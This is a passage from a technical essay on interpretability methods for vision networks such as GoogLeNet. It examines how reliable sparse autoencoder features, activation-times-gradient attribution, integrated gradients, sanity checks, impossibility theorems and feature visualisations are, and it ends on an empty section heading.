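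Even with an SAE, a feature that is active at one position may depend on other parts of the image. In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) traced features in CLIP back to the patches that caused them to activate, which often differed from the patches where they were active. One feature seemed to respond to an open mouth but also depended on the eyes and nose of a roaring face. Inserting the patches found by tracing restored the features more effectively than inserting the patches where they were most active.

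### Would another run find the same features?

An SAE starts from random values, and a different start can produce a different dictionary. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs four times on the same data, changing only the random start. They paired each direction in one dictionary with its best match in another and averaged the cosine similarities, so identical dictionaries would score 1. For one common type of SAE on DINOv2, the average was about 0.5. Older methods related to NMF were more consistent but rebuilt the activations less accurately.

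To make the dictionaries more consistent, the archetypal SAE requires every direction to be a weighted average of real activation vectors. This reportedly made them about as consistent as those of the older methods.

Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, dispute the explanation. In the archetypal experiments, every run started from the same dictionary, so the runs agreed perfectly before training. Brzozowski and Chung gave each run a different starting dictionary and trained on activations from a small language model. The average distance between the runs' dictionaries (one minus the cosine) fell to about 0.35 for archetypal SAEs and about 0.17 for ordinary ones. In that setting, the constraint made the runs converge more slowly.

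They also found that if all the activation vectors share a large common component, the measure makes any two directions close to the data look similar. The average cosine among the starting points computed for DINOv2 was 0.298, and it fell to about zero once they subtracted the common component.

This affects how far the split within a cell can be trusted. In the earlier example, an SAE with directions for ears and wheels divided h = (5, 2) into three parts ear and two parts wheel, with contributions of 6 and −6. Another training run might produce a direction for grass, (0, 1), instead of the one for wheels. That SAE would divide the same vector into five parts ear and two parts grass, with contributions of 10 and −10. Both dictionaries rebuild the vector perfectly and give the cell a total contribution of zero, but they differ in which features they find and how much the ear contributes.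 Training several SAEs from different starting dictionaries would show which parts of the split recur, and removing a feature from the activations would test whether the network used it.

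## Are the attribution scores correct?

The attribution scores are correct for mixed5b, the last module of GoogLeNet, but for earlier layers they are estimates that can be badly wrong. A position's score is correct if it equals how much the class's logit would fall if every activation at that position were set to zero.

### Why the last layer is exact

Draelos and Carin proved that the scores are exact for any convolutional network in which a single layer of weights turns the last convolutional layer's activations into logits. In such a network, the logit for a class is:

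logit = w₁·h₁ + w₂·h₂ + … + b

Here h₁ is the activation vector at position 1, w₁ is the list of the class's weights for the channels there, and b is the bias, a constant. The gradient of the logit with respect to h₁ is w₁ for every photograph. Position 1's score is therefore w₁·h₁, which is exactly what that position adds to the logit. The scores of all the positions add up to the logit minus b.

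GoogLeNet averages each channel over the 49 positions of mixed5b before computing the logits, so each position's score in that layer is w·h ÷ 49. Here h is the position's activations and w is the class's weights, which are the same at every position. For example, if the weights are 5 for ears and −1 for fur, a position with activations of 10 and 1 has a score of (50 − 1) ÷ 49 = 1. Silencing that position lowers the logit by exactly 1. Silencing several positions lowers it by the sum of their scores, because each position's contribution is independent of the others.

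The proof is about positions in the layer, so we can't tell which pixels mattered even from an exact score. Draelos and Carin also knew of no gradient-based method with a similar guarantee for every layer of every network.

How well a heatmap covers the object is a poor test of its accuracy. If a network recognises trains by the tracks, an accurate heatmap should highlight the tracks. Draelos and Carin showed people heatmaps from Grad-CAM and from HiResCAM, which uses the grid's formula. For 18 of 20 classes, people more often judged Grad-CAM's heatmap to be more focused on the object. But only HiResCAM's heatmaps matched the locations that the study's network used.

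### A score of zero for something that mattered

Suppose the layers after mixed4d turn an ear activation, a, into an output of min(a, 1). The output rises with a until a reaches 1, then stays at 1. If a = 2, lowering a slightly would not change the output, so the gradient is 0 and the attribution score is 2 × 0 = 0. But lowering a to 0 would reduce the output from 1 to 0.

This problem is known as saturation, and a single ordinary unit can cause it. For example, a unit might output 1 − a, or zero if that is negative, and lower the class score when it is active. Once a reaches 1, the unit outputs zero and no gradient passes through it. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) used this function in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* to argue against relying on gradients at a single point. They proposed that if two inputs differ in one feature and produce different outputs, that feature should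 get a non-zero score.

Their alternative, integrated gradients, uses the average gradient along a path from a baseline, which stands for the absence of the feature, to the actual value:

score = (value − baseline) × (average gradient between the baseline and the value)

In the example, the path runs from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so the average is 0.5 and the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is the true effect of removing the ear.

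Integrated gradients also corrects scores that are too high. In the earlier example, a unit subtracted 2 from an ear activation of 3, and the grid's score was 3 instead of 1. Along the path from 0 to 3, the gradient is 0 for the first two thirds and 1 for the last third, so the corrected score is 3 × ⅓ = 1.

Integrated gradients has a property called completeness, which means its scores always add up to the difference between the actual output and the output at the baseline. The grid's scores lack this property before the last layer, so a simple check for mixed4d is to add up the 196 scores for a class and compare the total with the fall in the logit when the whole layer is set to zero. A large gap means that the linear approximation has failed somewhere, but a small gap is weaker evidence that it holds, because errors at different positions can cancel out.

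Integrated gradients takes more computation. Sundararajan and colleagues usually needed between 20 and 300 steps along the path, each with its own gradient. An overlay with all 1,000 classes would need 20,000 to 300,000 gradient calculations instead of 1,000.

For images, they tested the method only on pixels, including the pixels of photographs classified by a network with the GoogLeNet architecture. The same calculation works on a hidden layer's activations, but their results don't show how much it would improve the scores there.

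### The choice of baseline and path

Integrated gradients requires choosing a baseline. For pixels, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black image. The natural choice for a hidden layer is zero activation everywhere, but perhaps no photograph would produce that. One could instead use the layer's average activations over many photographs. If the average ear activation were 1.5, the score for a = 2 in the first example would be 0, since min(a, 1) is 1 at both 1.5 and 2. The score from a zero baseline is also correct, but it compares the ear with no ear instead of with a typical photograph.

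The scores depend on the path when features interact. Suppose the network needs both an ear and a snout, so its output is the smaller of their activations. If the ear's activation is 1 and the snout's is 3, the output is 1. If we start from zero and raise the ear first, the output doesn't change until we raise the snout, so the snout gets all the credit. If we raise the snout first, the ear gets all the credit. Integrated gradients raises both in proportion along a straight path. The ear's activation stays smaller than the snout's, so the ear gets a score of 1 and the snout gets 0.

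Another method, Shapley–Shubik, averages over every order in which the features could be added, so it gives each feature 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues used this function as an example and considered the choice between the two results somewhat subjective, but they proved that the straight path is the only one that always treats interchangeable features equally.

The table adds a second case, in which either of two ears is enough. Both ears have an activation of 1, and the output is the smaller of their sum and 1.

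| Method | Ear and snout both needed | Either of two ears is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Grid's formula | 1 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 1 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Shapley–Shubik | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Fall in the output when each is removed alone | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |

Removing one feature at a time can also miss a feature's effect when another feature can substitute for it. With the two ears, removing either one changes nothing, but removing both lowers the output from 1 to 0. So when several cells in a grid show similar things, it's worth silencing them together as well as separately.

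Sundararajan and colleagues also proposed that two networks with identical outputs for every input should get identical scores. Ordinary gradients meet this condition, but methods with their own rules for passing the gradient back may not. One such rule is the relaxed max-pooling rule in the 2018 interface, which gave scores of 2.25 and 0.25 to activations of 3 and 1. A network could compute the same maximum without a pooling layer, as a + max(0, b − a) with a = 3 and b = 1, and the scores would then be 3 and 0. The scores for mixed4d therefore depend partly on how the network's designers wrote the calculation.

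### The defence offered in 2018

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* acknowledges that attribution can depend on the path. Its defence differs according to the distance between the layers.

The researchers treated the relationship between neighbouring layers as essentially linear and attribution between them as well founded. For layers further apart, they relied on their experience that attribution from the output to high-level features had been much more consistent than attribution to the input. They therefore believed that path dependence was not the main influence on the scores. They did not report measuring it, but they suggested that an interface could show users how much the attribution depends on the path.

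The claim is plausible for late layers. At mixed5b the path makes no difference, since the remaining calculation is linear, and each earlier module adds units that can switch on or off along the path. But we can't infer from this how large the effect is at mixed4d. One could measure it by calculating the scores along several paths and checking how often a cell's sign or its top classes change.

### A network that can't see part of the image

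Attribution is hard to test on an ordinary network because nobody knows the correct scores in advance. If a heatmap highlights the background, the method may be wrong, or the network may be using the background. Removing the highlighted pixels doesn't show which is true, because the altered image may be unlike anything the network saw in training.

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, got around this by building a network that can't use part of its input. They started from VGG16, an older image classifier, and removed its final pooling layer, so that its last convolutional layer had 14 × 14 positions. They then fixed at zero all the weights leading out of the bottom nine rows of that layer. As a result, the bottom 54 rows of pixels, or 24% of the image, can't affect the answer.

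The network still worked well after training on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. The correct class was among its top five answers for 87.0% of images, compared with 90.4% for the same network without the restriction. The researchers suggest that accuracy fell only slightly because the objects in ImageNet photographs tend to be near the centre.

The heatmaps were tested on two sets of 100 images, each with one animal in the visible part and another of the same kind in the unseen part. Images in the first set join pieces of two real photographs. For the second, an image generator drew one animal stacked on top of another. The table gives the square root of the sum of squared values in the unseen part, as a percentage of the same quantity for the whole heatmap. A heatmap with the same value everywhere would score 49.

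| Method | Joined photographs | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| ScoreCAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| AblationCAM | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| XGradCAM | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| GradCAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| EigenCAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |

All seven methods highlighted an animal that could not have influenced the answer. This happened because each method gives a channel one weight for the whole image. If a channel that detects ears raises the class score in the visible part, its activations in the unseen part get the same positive weight. The researchers computed these scores at a hidden layer and enlarged them to the size of the image.

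HiResCAM scored 0.0 on both sets. This is the most relevant result for activation grids because HiResCAM uses the same formula. The formula uses the gradient at each position, which is zero wherever the outgoing weights are zero, so HiResCAM could not have highlighted the bottom nine rows. At the last convolutional layer, the formula therefore avoids the serious error of giving a nonzero score to positions that the rest of the network ignores.

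The result doesn't show that the scores in the visible part were right. The restricted network has three layers of weights after its last convolutional layer, so the proof by Draelos and Carin doesn't apply to it, and saturation could still distort the scores.

HiResCAM also made the opposite error when the researchers enlarged its heatmaps. The heatmaps were blank over 61% of the image, although only 24% of the image was invisible to the network. Pixels in the rest of the blank area, 37% of the image, can affect the answer because the receptive fields of positions in the top five rows extend down into it. The scores correctly mark the positions below those rows as unused, but it is a mistake to treat a position as a description of the pixels at the same place in the image.

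### Does the score depend on what the network learned?

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests that don't require knowing the correct attribution scores. In the parameter-randomisation test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the heatmaps before and after. In the data-randomisation test, they trained a network on shuffled labels, so that it had to memorise its training images. A heatmap that barely changes in these tests can't reveal much about what the network learned.

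Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, failed. In the parameter test, its heatmaps stayed the same no matter how many layers were random, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes without training.

The results were mixed for integrated gradients and Gradient × Input. A bird's shape remained visible in the heatmaps after several blocks of layers had random weights. But the signs changed so much that the ranking of pixels from most negative to most positive became unrelated to the original almost immediately. A viewer could easily miss this, because multiplying by the input preserves the outline of the photographed object.

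In the study, only Grad-CAM and a variant that combines it with guided backpropagation used a hidden layer. The other methods scored pixels, and the study didn't test the grid's exact formula. Draelos and Carin argue that HiResCAM avoids the problem with Gradient × Input because it doesn't multiply by the raw image.

This is only partly reassuring, since the formula does multiply by the layer's activations. Randomising only the layers after mixed4d would leave those activations unchanged. If they were ten times as large over the dog as over the background, and the random gradients were of similar size everywhere, the scores over the dog would still tend to be about ten times as large, though with random signs. An overlay that showed only the size of the scores would keep the outline of the dog. The signs and the list of top classes should change, so a randomisation test of an activation grid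 should compare those.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) questioned what the tests measure and found that the results depend on the images. It used pictures containing two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided backpropagation now passed, because its heatmaps highlighted whichever object determined the label and differed visibly from those of a random network. When a picture contains only one object, a heatmap may highlight that object under almost any weights, so an unchanged heatmap is harder to interpret.

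*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) supported part of the original result. Every method it tested that left the gradients unmodified was sensitive to random weights, though some of the behaviour depended on how the weights were randomised. The grid's relaxed max-pooling rule modifies the gradient, so this finding may not apply to the mixed4d overlay. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the test to HiT, an image classifier that produces its own patch-level heatmaps, and found that these heatmaps changed substantially when the weights were random. This test did not cover activation × gradient.

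Passing these tests is a minimum requirement. A method could still pass by producing one wrong heatmap for the trained network and a different wrong one for the random network. Grad-CAM passed in 2018, yet it highlighted the unseen animals in the experiment by Taimeskhanov and colleagues.

### What the impossibility theorems cover

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that some widely used methods can answer certain questions no better than by guessing. Its main theorem is about methods that are both complete and linear. Linear here means that whenever the output is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a method related to Shapley–Shubik, meet both conditions.

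The questions are about what happens near the actual input, such as whether a slightly stronger ear activation would raise or lower the output. The table shows why completeness doesn't help answer them. It lists three ways a network's output might depend on the ear activation, which is 2 at the actual input and 0 at the baseline.

| Output | Fall if the ear is removed | Integrated gradients | Effect of a slightly stronger ear | Grid's formula |
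|---|---|---|---|---|
| min(a, 1) | 1 | 1 | None | 0 |
| a ÷ 2 | 1 | 1 | Output rises | 1 |
| 2a up to a = 1, then 3 − a | 1 | 1 | Output falls | −2 |

Integrated gradients gives 1 every time, because the output always goes from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual value. Someone who saw only that score couldn't tell whether the output was rising, falling or flat.

The theorem generalises this. Suppose a person has to decide between two possible behaviours near the input, knowing nothing about the network except the score. For each behaviour, take the person's chance of being right on the network where that chance is lowest. The two chances add up to at most 1, which is the total that tossing a coin gives. The result also assumes that the networks considered could take almost any piecewise linear shape, and that the baseline lies at least partly outside the neighbourhood. A score can still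 be correct. In the table, integrated gradients gives the correct effect of removing the ear in all three cases.

The theorem doesn't apply to the grid's formula, which isn't complete for layers before mixed5b. At mixed5b the formula is complete, but the remaining calculation is linear, so the theorem's assumption about the network's shape fails and the scores are exact. If someone replaced the grid's scores for mixed4d with integrated gradients, the theorem would probably apply, because the layers that follow are far from linear.

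Bilodeau and colleagues also proved that the plain gradient can always be used to determine whether a sufficiently small change to a feature affects the output. Similarly, if the grid is computed with the true gradient, a score of 3 means that strengthening every activation at that position by 1% would raise the logit by about 0.03. This estimate is reliable for a small change, but people usually want to know what would happen if the ear weren't there at all.

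The researchers also tested five methods on small trained networks, using five tabular datasets and three image datasets. Integrated gradients and SHAP did about as well as guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and two other local methods did better on some of the tabular datasets, but on images every method did about as well as guessing. Each feature in the image experiments was a single pixel, which is much less meaningful than the activation vector at a position, so these experiments provide little evidence about hidden-layer scores.

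Bilodeau and colleagues recommend instead deciding exactly what one wants to know, then running the network many times to find out. In one of their examples, checking whether a network is sensitive to small changes in ten pixels takes about 20,000 runs. The equivalent for an activation grid is to silence each position of mixed4d in turn, which takes only 196 runs. Each run gives the exact effect on every class, but only for silencing that position on its own.

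A more recent paper, *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be at once faithful, complete and stable when the model is retrained. "Complete" here seems to mean that the ranking orders every pair of features, not that the scores add up to the output. If two features carry nearly the same information, one trained model may rely on the first and an equally accurate one on the second, so a ranking that is faithful to each model has to change between them. The paper's worked examples include decision-tree ensembles and lasso regression, which are much simpler than image networks, but the main theorem doesn't depend on the type of model.

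Neighbouring positions in mixed4d are strongly correlated because their receptive fields overlap almost completely. Features that usually appear together, such as a dog's ears and snout, are strongly correlated too. The theorem doesn't make the scores wrong for a particular GoogLeNet with fixed weights. But if its top-scoring cell shows an ear, another GoogLeNet trained on the same photographs might rely more on the snout. A claim about how such networks recognise Labradors would need scores from several of them.

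## Do the pictures show what the layer detects?

The picture in a cell shows something that would make the layer respond roughly as it did to the photograph, but something else in the photograph may have produced that response. If the cell over the dog's head shows a floppy ear, a viewer will conclude that an ear in the photograph produced v, the activation vector recorded at that position. That conclusion is safe only if the network processes the synthetic image much as it processes photographs, and if nothing very different from an ear could have produced the same v.

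### Do visualisations and photographs activate the same units?

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, compared how GoogLeNet processes feature visualisations and photographs. They visualised output units because each one stands for a known class. Different photographs of cats should activate many of the same units in the layers before the output, such as units that respond to paws. If a visualisation of the cat class explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate many of those units too.

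For each pair of images, they calculated the Spearman correlation between the two sets of activations at each layer. This measure ranks a layer's activations from weakest to strongest for each image and checks how well the two rankings agree. It is 1 if they agree completely and about 0 if they are unrelated. The researchers then rescaled the results so that 1 was the similarity between photographs of the same class and 0 was the similarity between photographs of different classes:

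score = (visualisation's similarity to its class − similarity between classes) / (similarity within a class − similarity between classes)

For example, suppose the correlation at some layer is 0.4 between two photographs of cats and 0.2 between a photograph of a cat and one of an aeroplane. If a visualisation of the cat class has a correlation of 0.25 with photographs of cats, its score is (0.25 − 0.2) ÷ (0.4 − 0.2) = 0.25.

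A full comparison would have taken about 1,800 years of computing, so the researchers chose ten classes at random and made ten visualisations of each. They left out photographs that the network misclassified.

The visualisations scored close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers, which means that a visualisation of a class was only about as similar to photographs of that class as photographs of unrelated classes are. The scores rose in the last third. Two other measures of similarity gave the same pattern. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that feature visualisations do not explain how networks process natural images.

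Visualisations look unlike any photograph, which might explain their low scores. To test this, the researchers calculated new baselines from NINCO, a set of photographs of things that belong to none of the network's classes. In all but the last few layers, two NINCO photographs of the same kind of thing still activated the network more similarly than a visualisation and a photograph of the same class did. Unfamiliar content therefore can't explain the low scores, although visualisations may be far less like the network's training images than anything in NINCO is.

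Layout could explain part of the gap. The correlation covers every channel at every position, so it also depends on where features appear. Photographs of cats often have the animal near the middle with a background around it, while a visualisation tends to repeat its pattern across the whole frame. The two could share many features and still have a low correlation.

Geirhos and colleagues tested only output units, so applying their result to activation grids is an inference. A class visualisation targets a single number, which can be produced by many different patterns of activity in the hidden layers. The program that makes a grid cell uses all the channels that were active in mixed4d, so the picture's activations at that layer should have some similarity to the photograph's. But the picture may still produce them through different activity in the earlier layers. For example, an ear channel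 might respond to the outline of the dog's ear in the photograph and to a dense fur texture in the picture.

One could test this by using the activations in mixed3a to mixed4c to measure how similar a cell's picture is to a crop of the photograph around the same position. The similarity scale would run from 0, for crops from unrelated positions, to 1, for crops from other photographs with nearly the same activation vector v.

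Even a high score would not prove that a picture is right. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to grass in a network whose training photographs always show cows on grass. A realistic picture of a cow on grass would get a high score, even though the unit does not respond to the cow.

They also showed how to make GoogLeNet's visualisations display arbitrary pictures, such as the Mona Lisa, while reducing its accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

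### What a peak reveals about the rest of a function

Geirhos and colleagues also proved that a visualisation alone can't guarantee correct predictions of how a unit will respond to other images. Their argument has five steps:

1. A unit is a function, f. It takes an image, x, and outputs a number, f(x), between some lowest and highest value.
2. Activation maximisation, the search for an image that activates a unit as strongly as possible, reveals at most where f peaks and how high the peak is. The proof also assumes that the reader knows where f is lowest and what its value is there.
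3. Someone who understands f should be able to predict f(x) for a new image.
4. A reader who always guesses the value halfway between the lowest and the highest is never wrong by more than half the range.
5. For any method of prediction based on the visualisation, and any function that isn't constant, another function has the same peak and the same lowest point but makes the method wrong by at least half the range somewhere.

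Predictions from the visualisation are therefore not guaranteed to be more accurate than the halfway guess. For example, suppose x is a single number from 0 to 1, and f(x) has its lowest value, 0, at x = 0 and its highest value, 1, at x = 1. The function could stay at 0 until x = 0.5 and then climb steadily to 1, or it could climb steadily to 1 by x = 0.5 and then stay there. At x = 0.5, f(x) is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second, so any prediction for that point is wrong by at least 0.5 in one of the two cases.

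The proof covers neural networks in general and several simpler kinds of function. Knowing that f is convex, meaning that its graph never rises above the straight line between any two of its points, lowers the guaranteed error only from half the range to a quarter.

Prediction can fail even for affine functions, which are weighted sums plus a constant. Suppose two units respond to the amounts of ear and grass in an image, each between 0 and 1:

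A = 0.1 + 0.9 × ear − 0.1 × grass

B = 0.9 + 0.1 × ear − 0.9 × grass

| Image | Ear | Grass | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grass only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ear only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Ear and grass | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The visualisation of either unit would show an ear without grass, so nobody could tell from the picture that unit A responds mainly to the ear and unit B mainly to the absence of grass. A unit with only one input doesn't have this problem, because the highest and lowest points determine the whole line.

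An activation grid is made from the layer's recorded response to the photograph, so nobody has to predict that response. But anyone who says the ear produced v is predicting that v would have been different without the ear. The program never ran the network on an image without the ear, so the theorem gives reason to doubt this prediction.

### How much the theorem rules out

The theorem describes the worst case. It shows that a misleading function exists for every set of extremes, but not how often training produces one. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge this and leave the question open. They point out that their counterexamples are simple functions, which training could easily produce.

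Trained units may be easier to predict than the worst case. *Possible research directions to improve the mechanistic explanation of neural networks*, a post on the Alignment Forum, mentions that the most common activation function is linear above zero, so weak responses might come from weaker versions of whatever causes strong ones. The post also mentions that the whole network may be so nonlinear that an image with a weak response shows something different in kind.

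Geirhos and colleagues found some preliminary evidence that more linear units are easier to interpret. For 84 units of GoogLeNet, they measured how sharply the optimisation path turned in its first steps. People tended to interpret units with straighter paths better, with a rank correlation of −0.36 between turning and interpretability. The researchers found no relationship between interpretability and another measure of straightness, based on the whole path.

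Real photographs can show some of what a visualisation leaves out. *Feature Visualization* describes a channel in mixed4a whose picture shows two eyes and downward curves, which suggests the top of a dog's head. The researchers then optimised several pictures together, with a reward for differences between them. Some of the new pictures had no eyes, and one had upward curves, so the channel seemed to respond mostly to fur texture. Photographs broadly confirmed this, and one showed a spoon with a texture and colour similar to dog fur.

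The same approach would work for a grid cell. One could search a collection of photographs for positions whose activation vectors are close to v and crop the area around each. If nearly all the crops show floppy ears, the cell's picture is probably a fair description of what the layer detected. If some show folded cloth, we can't conclude from v alone that the layer detected an ear.

Photographs pass the similarity check by definition, but the theorem also applies to them, because two functions can have the same five or ten strongest examples and still behave differently on other inputs. Geirhos and colleagues nevertheless recommend combining visualisations with photographs. They accept visualisations as a way to explore a network, but not to confirm a hypothesis about it.

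An essay also called *Feature Visualization*, on the website Explainable Intelligent Systems, similarly concludes that intelligible pictures are weak evidence that the network itself is intelligible. Researchers develop these methods by adjusting the program, looking at the pictures, and keeping the changes that make the pictures more intelligible. The essay compares this to running many statistical analyses and reporting the one that gives a significant result. Psychologists can guard against that by specifying an analysis in advance, but researchers don't do this for feature visualisation.

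In the dog example, the cell's picture is a good reason to suspect that mixed4d responded to a floppy ear. Covering the ear and measuring the change in v would test this.

### Feeding a picture back into the network

An activation grid has one advantage over a visualisation of a single unit because the program records the response that each picture should match. We can run the finished picture through the network to the same layer, read off its activation vector, h, and calculate the cosine between h and the recorded vector, v.

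In the earlier example with v = (3, 4, 0) for ears, fur and grass, a picture with h = (3, 4, 1) has a cosine of 0.98, which is a close match. A picture with h = (3, 4, 50) has a cosine of about 0.1, and comparing the entries shows that the large grass value causes the mismatch.

Activations in mixed4d are never negative, and some channels are active for almost any image, so even two unrelated vectors can have a cosine well above 0. Each cosine therefore has to be judged against a baseline. One could get a baseline by comparing each v with the pictures from all 196 cells. A cell's own picture reveals little about that cell if it matches v no better than a picture from the other side of the photograph.

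In *How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time*, Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2023) ran a similar check on whole layers. They recorded the activations of ResNet50 for photographs of wild animals' faces and rebuilt an image from each set. They then fed each photograph and its rebuilt image into a second network and calculated the cosine between their activation vectors at every position.

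The researchers used a second network because an optimised image can contain patterns that work only on the network used to make it. The table gives the average cosines for 500 photographs when the second network was VGG19, an older classifier. The last column is for images generated by a generative adversarial network (GAN), which received the activations through a small trained conversion step.

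| Stage of ResNet50 | Optimisation without constraints | Optimisation with waves, independent colours and shifts | GAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (earliest) | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| 4 (latest) | 0.15 | 0.43 | 0.29 |

The match worsened with depth for all three methods. In the later stages, the constraints that make pictures legible also made them more accurate, raising the cosine from 0.15 to 0.43 at stage 4. The constraints seem to remove patterns that affect one network but have little effect on another.

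The result depends on which second network is used. When Herdt and colleagues used ResNet34, unconstrained optimisation had the highest cosines at the first two stages, 0.97 and 0.93. ResNet34 and ResNet50 both have layers that skip pixels in a fixed pattern, so fine patterns that suit one may also suit the other. VGG19 reduces resolution by max pooling instead. A check that feeds the picture back into the same network would be even easier to pass.

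These cosines are only a rough guide to what a grid would score. Herdt and colleagues optimised images to reproduce a whole layer's activations as exactly as possible. The grid program maximises a dot product and uses a separate small image for each position, so its pictures may well score lower.

Some vectors may also be impossible to match across a whole picture. Herdt and Maass (2024), in *Visualize and Paint GAN Activations*, took single activation vectors from GANs and copied each one to every position of the layer. A vector for fur gave an image full of fur, but a vector for eyes could give one long, stretched eye. The method worked better when other activations surrounded the copies. They used cosines to compare two pictures of the same vector, not a picture with the original vector, so their results don't show how accurate the pictures were.

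If image classifiers behave similarly, an eye in a grid cell needs surroundings that don't look like an eye. The program scores the average over the whole small image, so those surroundings lower the score. The check should report the cosine at each position as well as for the average.

Even a cosine of 1 would leave some doubt, because different images can produce the same activation vector. A low cosine is more informative because it shows that the picture does not reproduce the layer's response.

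### What the constraints add and remove

The constraints that keep a picture legible also affect what it shows. *Feature Visualization* places them on a spectrum from weak to strong. A weakly constrained picture contains little that is irrelevant to the unit, but it may contain patterns that never occur in photographs. Strong constraints make the picture more realistic, but they may also add things that merely accompany what the unit responds to. For a unit that responds to beaks, the picture might show a whole bird on a branch.

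When Herdt and colleagues rebuilt images from stage 3 of ResNet50, the GAN produced sharp animals with invented fur patterns, and lost the lighting and some of the colour of the originals. The optimised images were noisier, but their cosine was higher, 0.65 compared with 0.58. Someone judging by eye would probably have trusted the method with the lower cosine.

Constraints can also remove patterns from the picture that the layer does detect. The Alignment Forum post cites research showing that image classifiers use fine patterns that people don't notice but that help to predict the class. If mixed4d responded partly to such a pattern in the dog's fur, Lucid's random shifts would suppress it, and the picture would show only the part of the response that people can recognise.

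The post's writer worried about this because researchers did not always report their constraints. The writer became less concerned after corresponding with Chris Olah, because one prominent series of articles had relied mainly on padding, shifts, resizing and rotation. But according to the essay from Explainable Intelligent Systems, nobody has conclusively shown that the fine patterns are absent from natural images.

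Constraints are still needed when the score puts more weight on the angle. *Probing the Probes* (2025) optimised images to match directions that stand for concepts such as "car" or "cat". Its score was the dot product divided by |h|, so it depended only on the angle. Without further constraints, the images often showed the same fine patterns. Randomly altering the images between steps brought out exaggerated features of the concepts, though the pictures could still be hard to interpret.

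People also choose the number of steps by eye. For one of their figures, Geirhos and colleagues stopped some visualisations after 6 or 32 steps and others after 512, depending on which looked best. They say there is no principled way to decide.

Although constraints can cause errors, Geirhos and colleagues note that the right kind could make an affine unit predictable. If the constraint limits the input's overall size, the input that activates the unit most has entries in the same proportions as the unit's weights, so the picture reveals the weights.

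Making the same cell several times with different constraints can help separate what comes from v from what the constraints add. If the ear appears whether the constraint is random shifts alone, blurring or an image generator, it probably comes from v, while a background that appears only with the generator probably comes from the generator.

### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Some newer methods aim for realistic pictures without losing the connection to the network. *VITAL* takes photographs or crops that strongly activate a unit and records how each channel's activations are distributed in selected layers. It then optimises an image to have similar distributions, rather than to maximise the unit's activation. If a channel that detects ears is active at a few positions in the photographs, a picture with twenty ears is a poor match, even though it would activate the channel more.

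Matching the activations of photographs should make the pictures more similar to photographs in the layers that VITAL matches, so a good score on the check by Geirhos and colleagues would partly result from the matching. The method can also copy irrelevant content, such as grass if most photographs of beaks also show it. VITAL therefore weights each activation by its relevance to the unit, as estimated by an attribution method, so the picture depends on that method's accuracy.

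*DEXTER* (2025) uses a stronger constraint. It optimises a text prompt for Stable Diffusion, an image generator, so that the image activates chosen units in a classifier. The pictures look realistic, but they show only what a prompt can convey to the generator. They might miss an unnamed difference between two kinds of floppy ear, for example.

It is easier to score how realistic a visualisation looks than how faithfully it shows what a layer detects. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) scored visualisations by how closely they resembled photographs of the same class, both as images and in a network's intermediate layers. Methods that have learned what photographs look like score higher almost automatically. The work also scores transferability and cautions that none of its scores is sufficient alone.

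Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat faithfulness and realism as two quantities to balance. They replace the single best picture with a whole distribution of images. It must reach a chosen average activation, which is their measure of faithfulness, while staying as close as possible to the distribution of natural images. The solution is:

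new probability of an image ∝ its natural probability × exp(β × its activation)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and β sets how strongly activation counts. Suppose that natural images come in only three kinds:

| Kind of image | Activation | Natural share | Share with β = 1 | Share with β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No dog | 0 | 90% | 67% | 16% |
| Dog with upright ears | 1 | 9% | 18% | 12% |
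| Dog with floppy ears | 3 | 1% | 15% | 72% |

As β rises, floppy ears come to dominate, but the weaker examples remain visible. A picture that maximises activation would show only the floppy ears, or something no photograph contains.

Zhou and colleagues compared this rule with a simple cut-off, which keeps only images above a certain activation. They used a toy problem with two-dimensional points instead of images, and set both methods to the same average activation. At the highest average tested, the new rule's distribution was 0.51 away from the natural one, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.62 for the cut-off. The new rule's distribution also changed less when they raised the target average slightly.

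They then used a diffusion model to draw images according to the rule for features of DINOv3, a large vision transformer, and report that the method works well in practice. They measured faithfulness by whether the images strongly activate one feature, which is a less demanding test than reproducing the 528 activations behind a grid cell. The method could be adapted to a grid by replacing the feature's activation with the cosine between h and v. If some samples then showed ears and others showed folded cloth, they would reveal an ambiguity that a single picture hides, although the diffusion model would still supply many of the details.

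## Do the pictures help people predict what a network will do?

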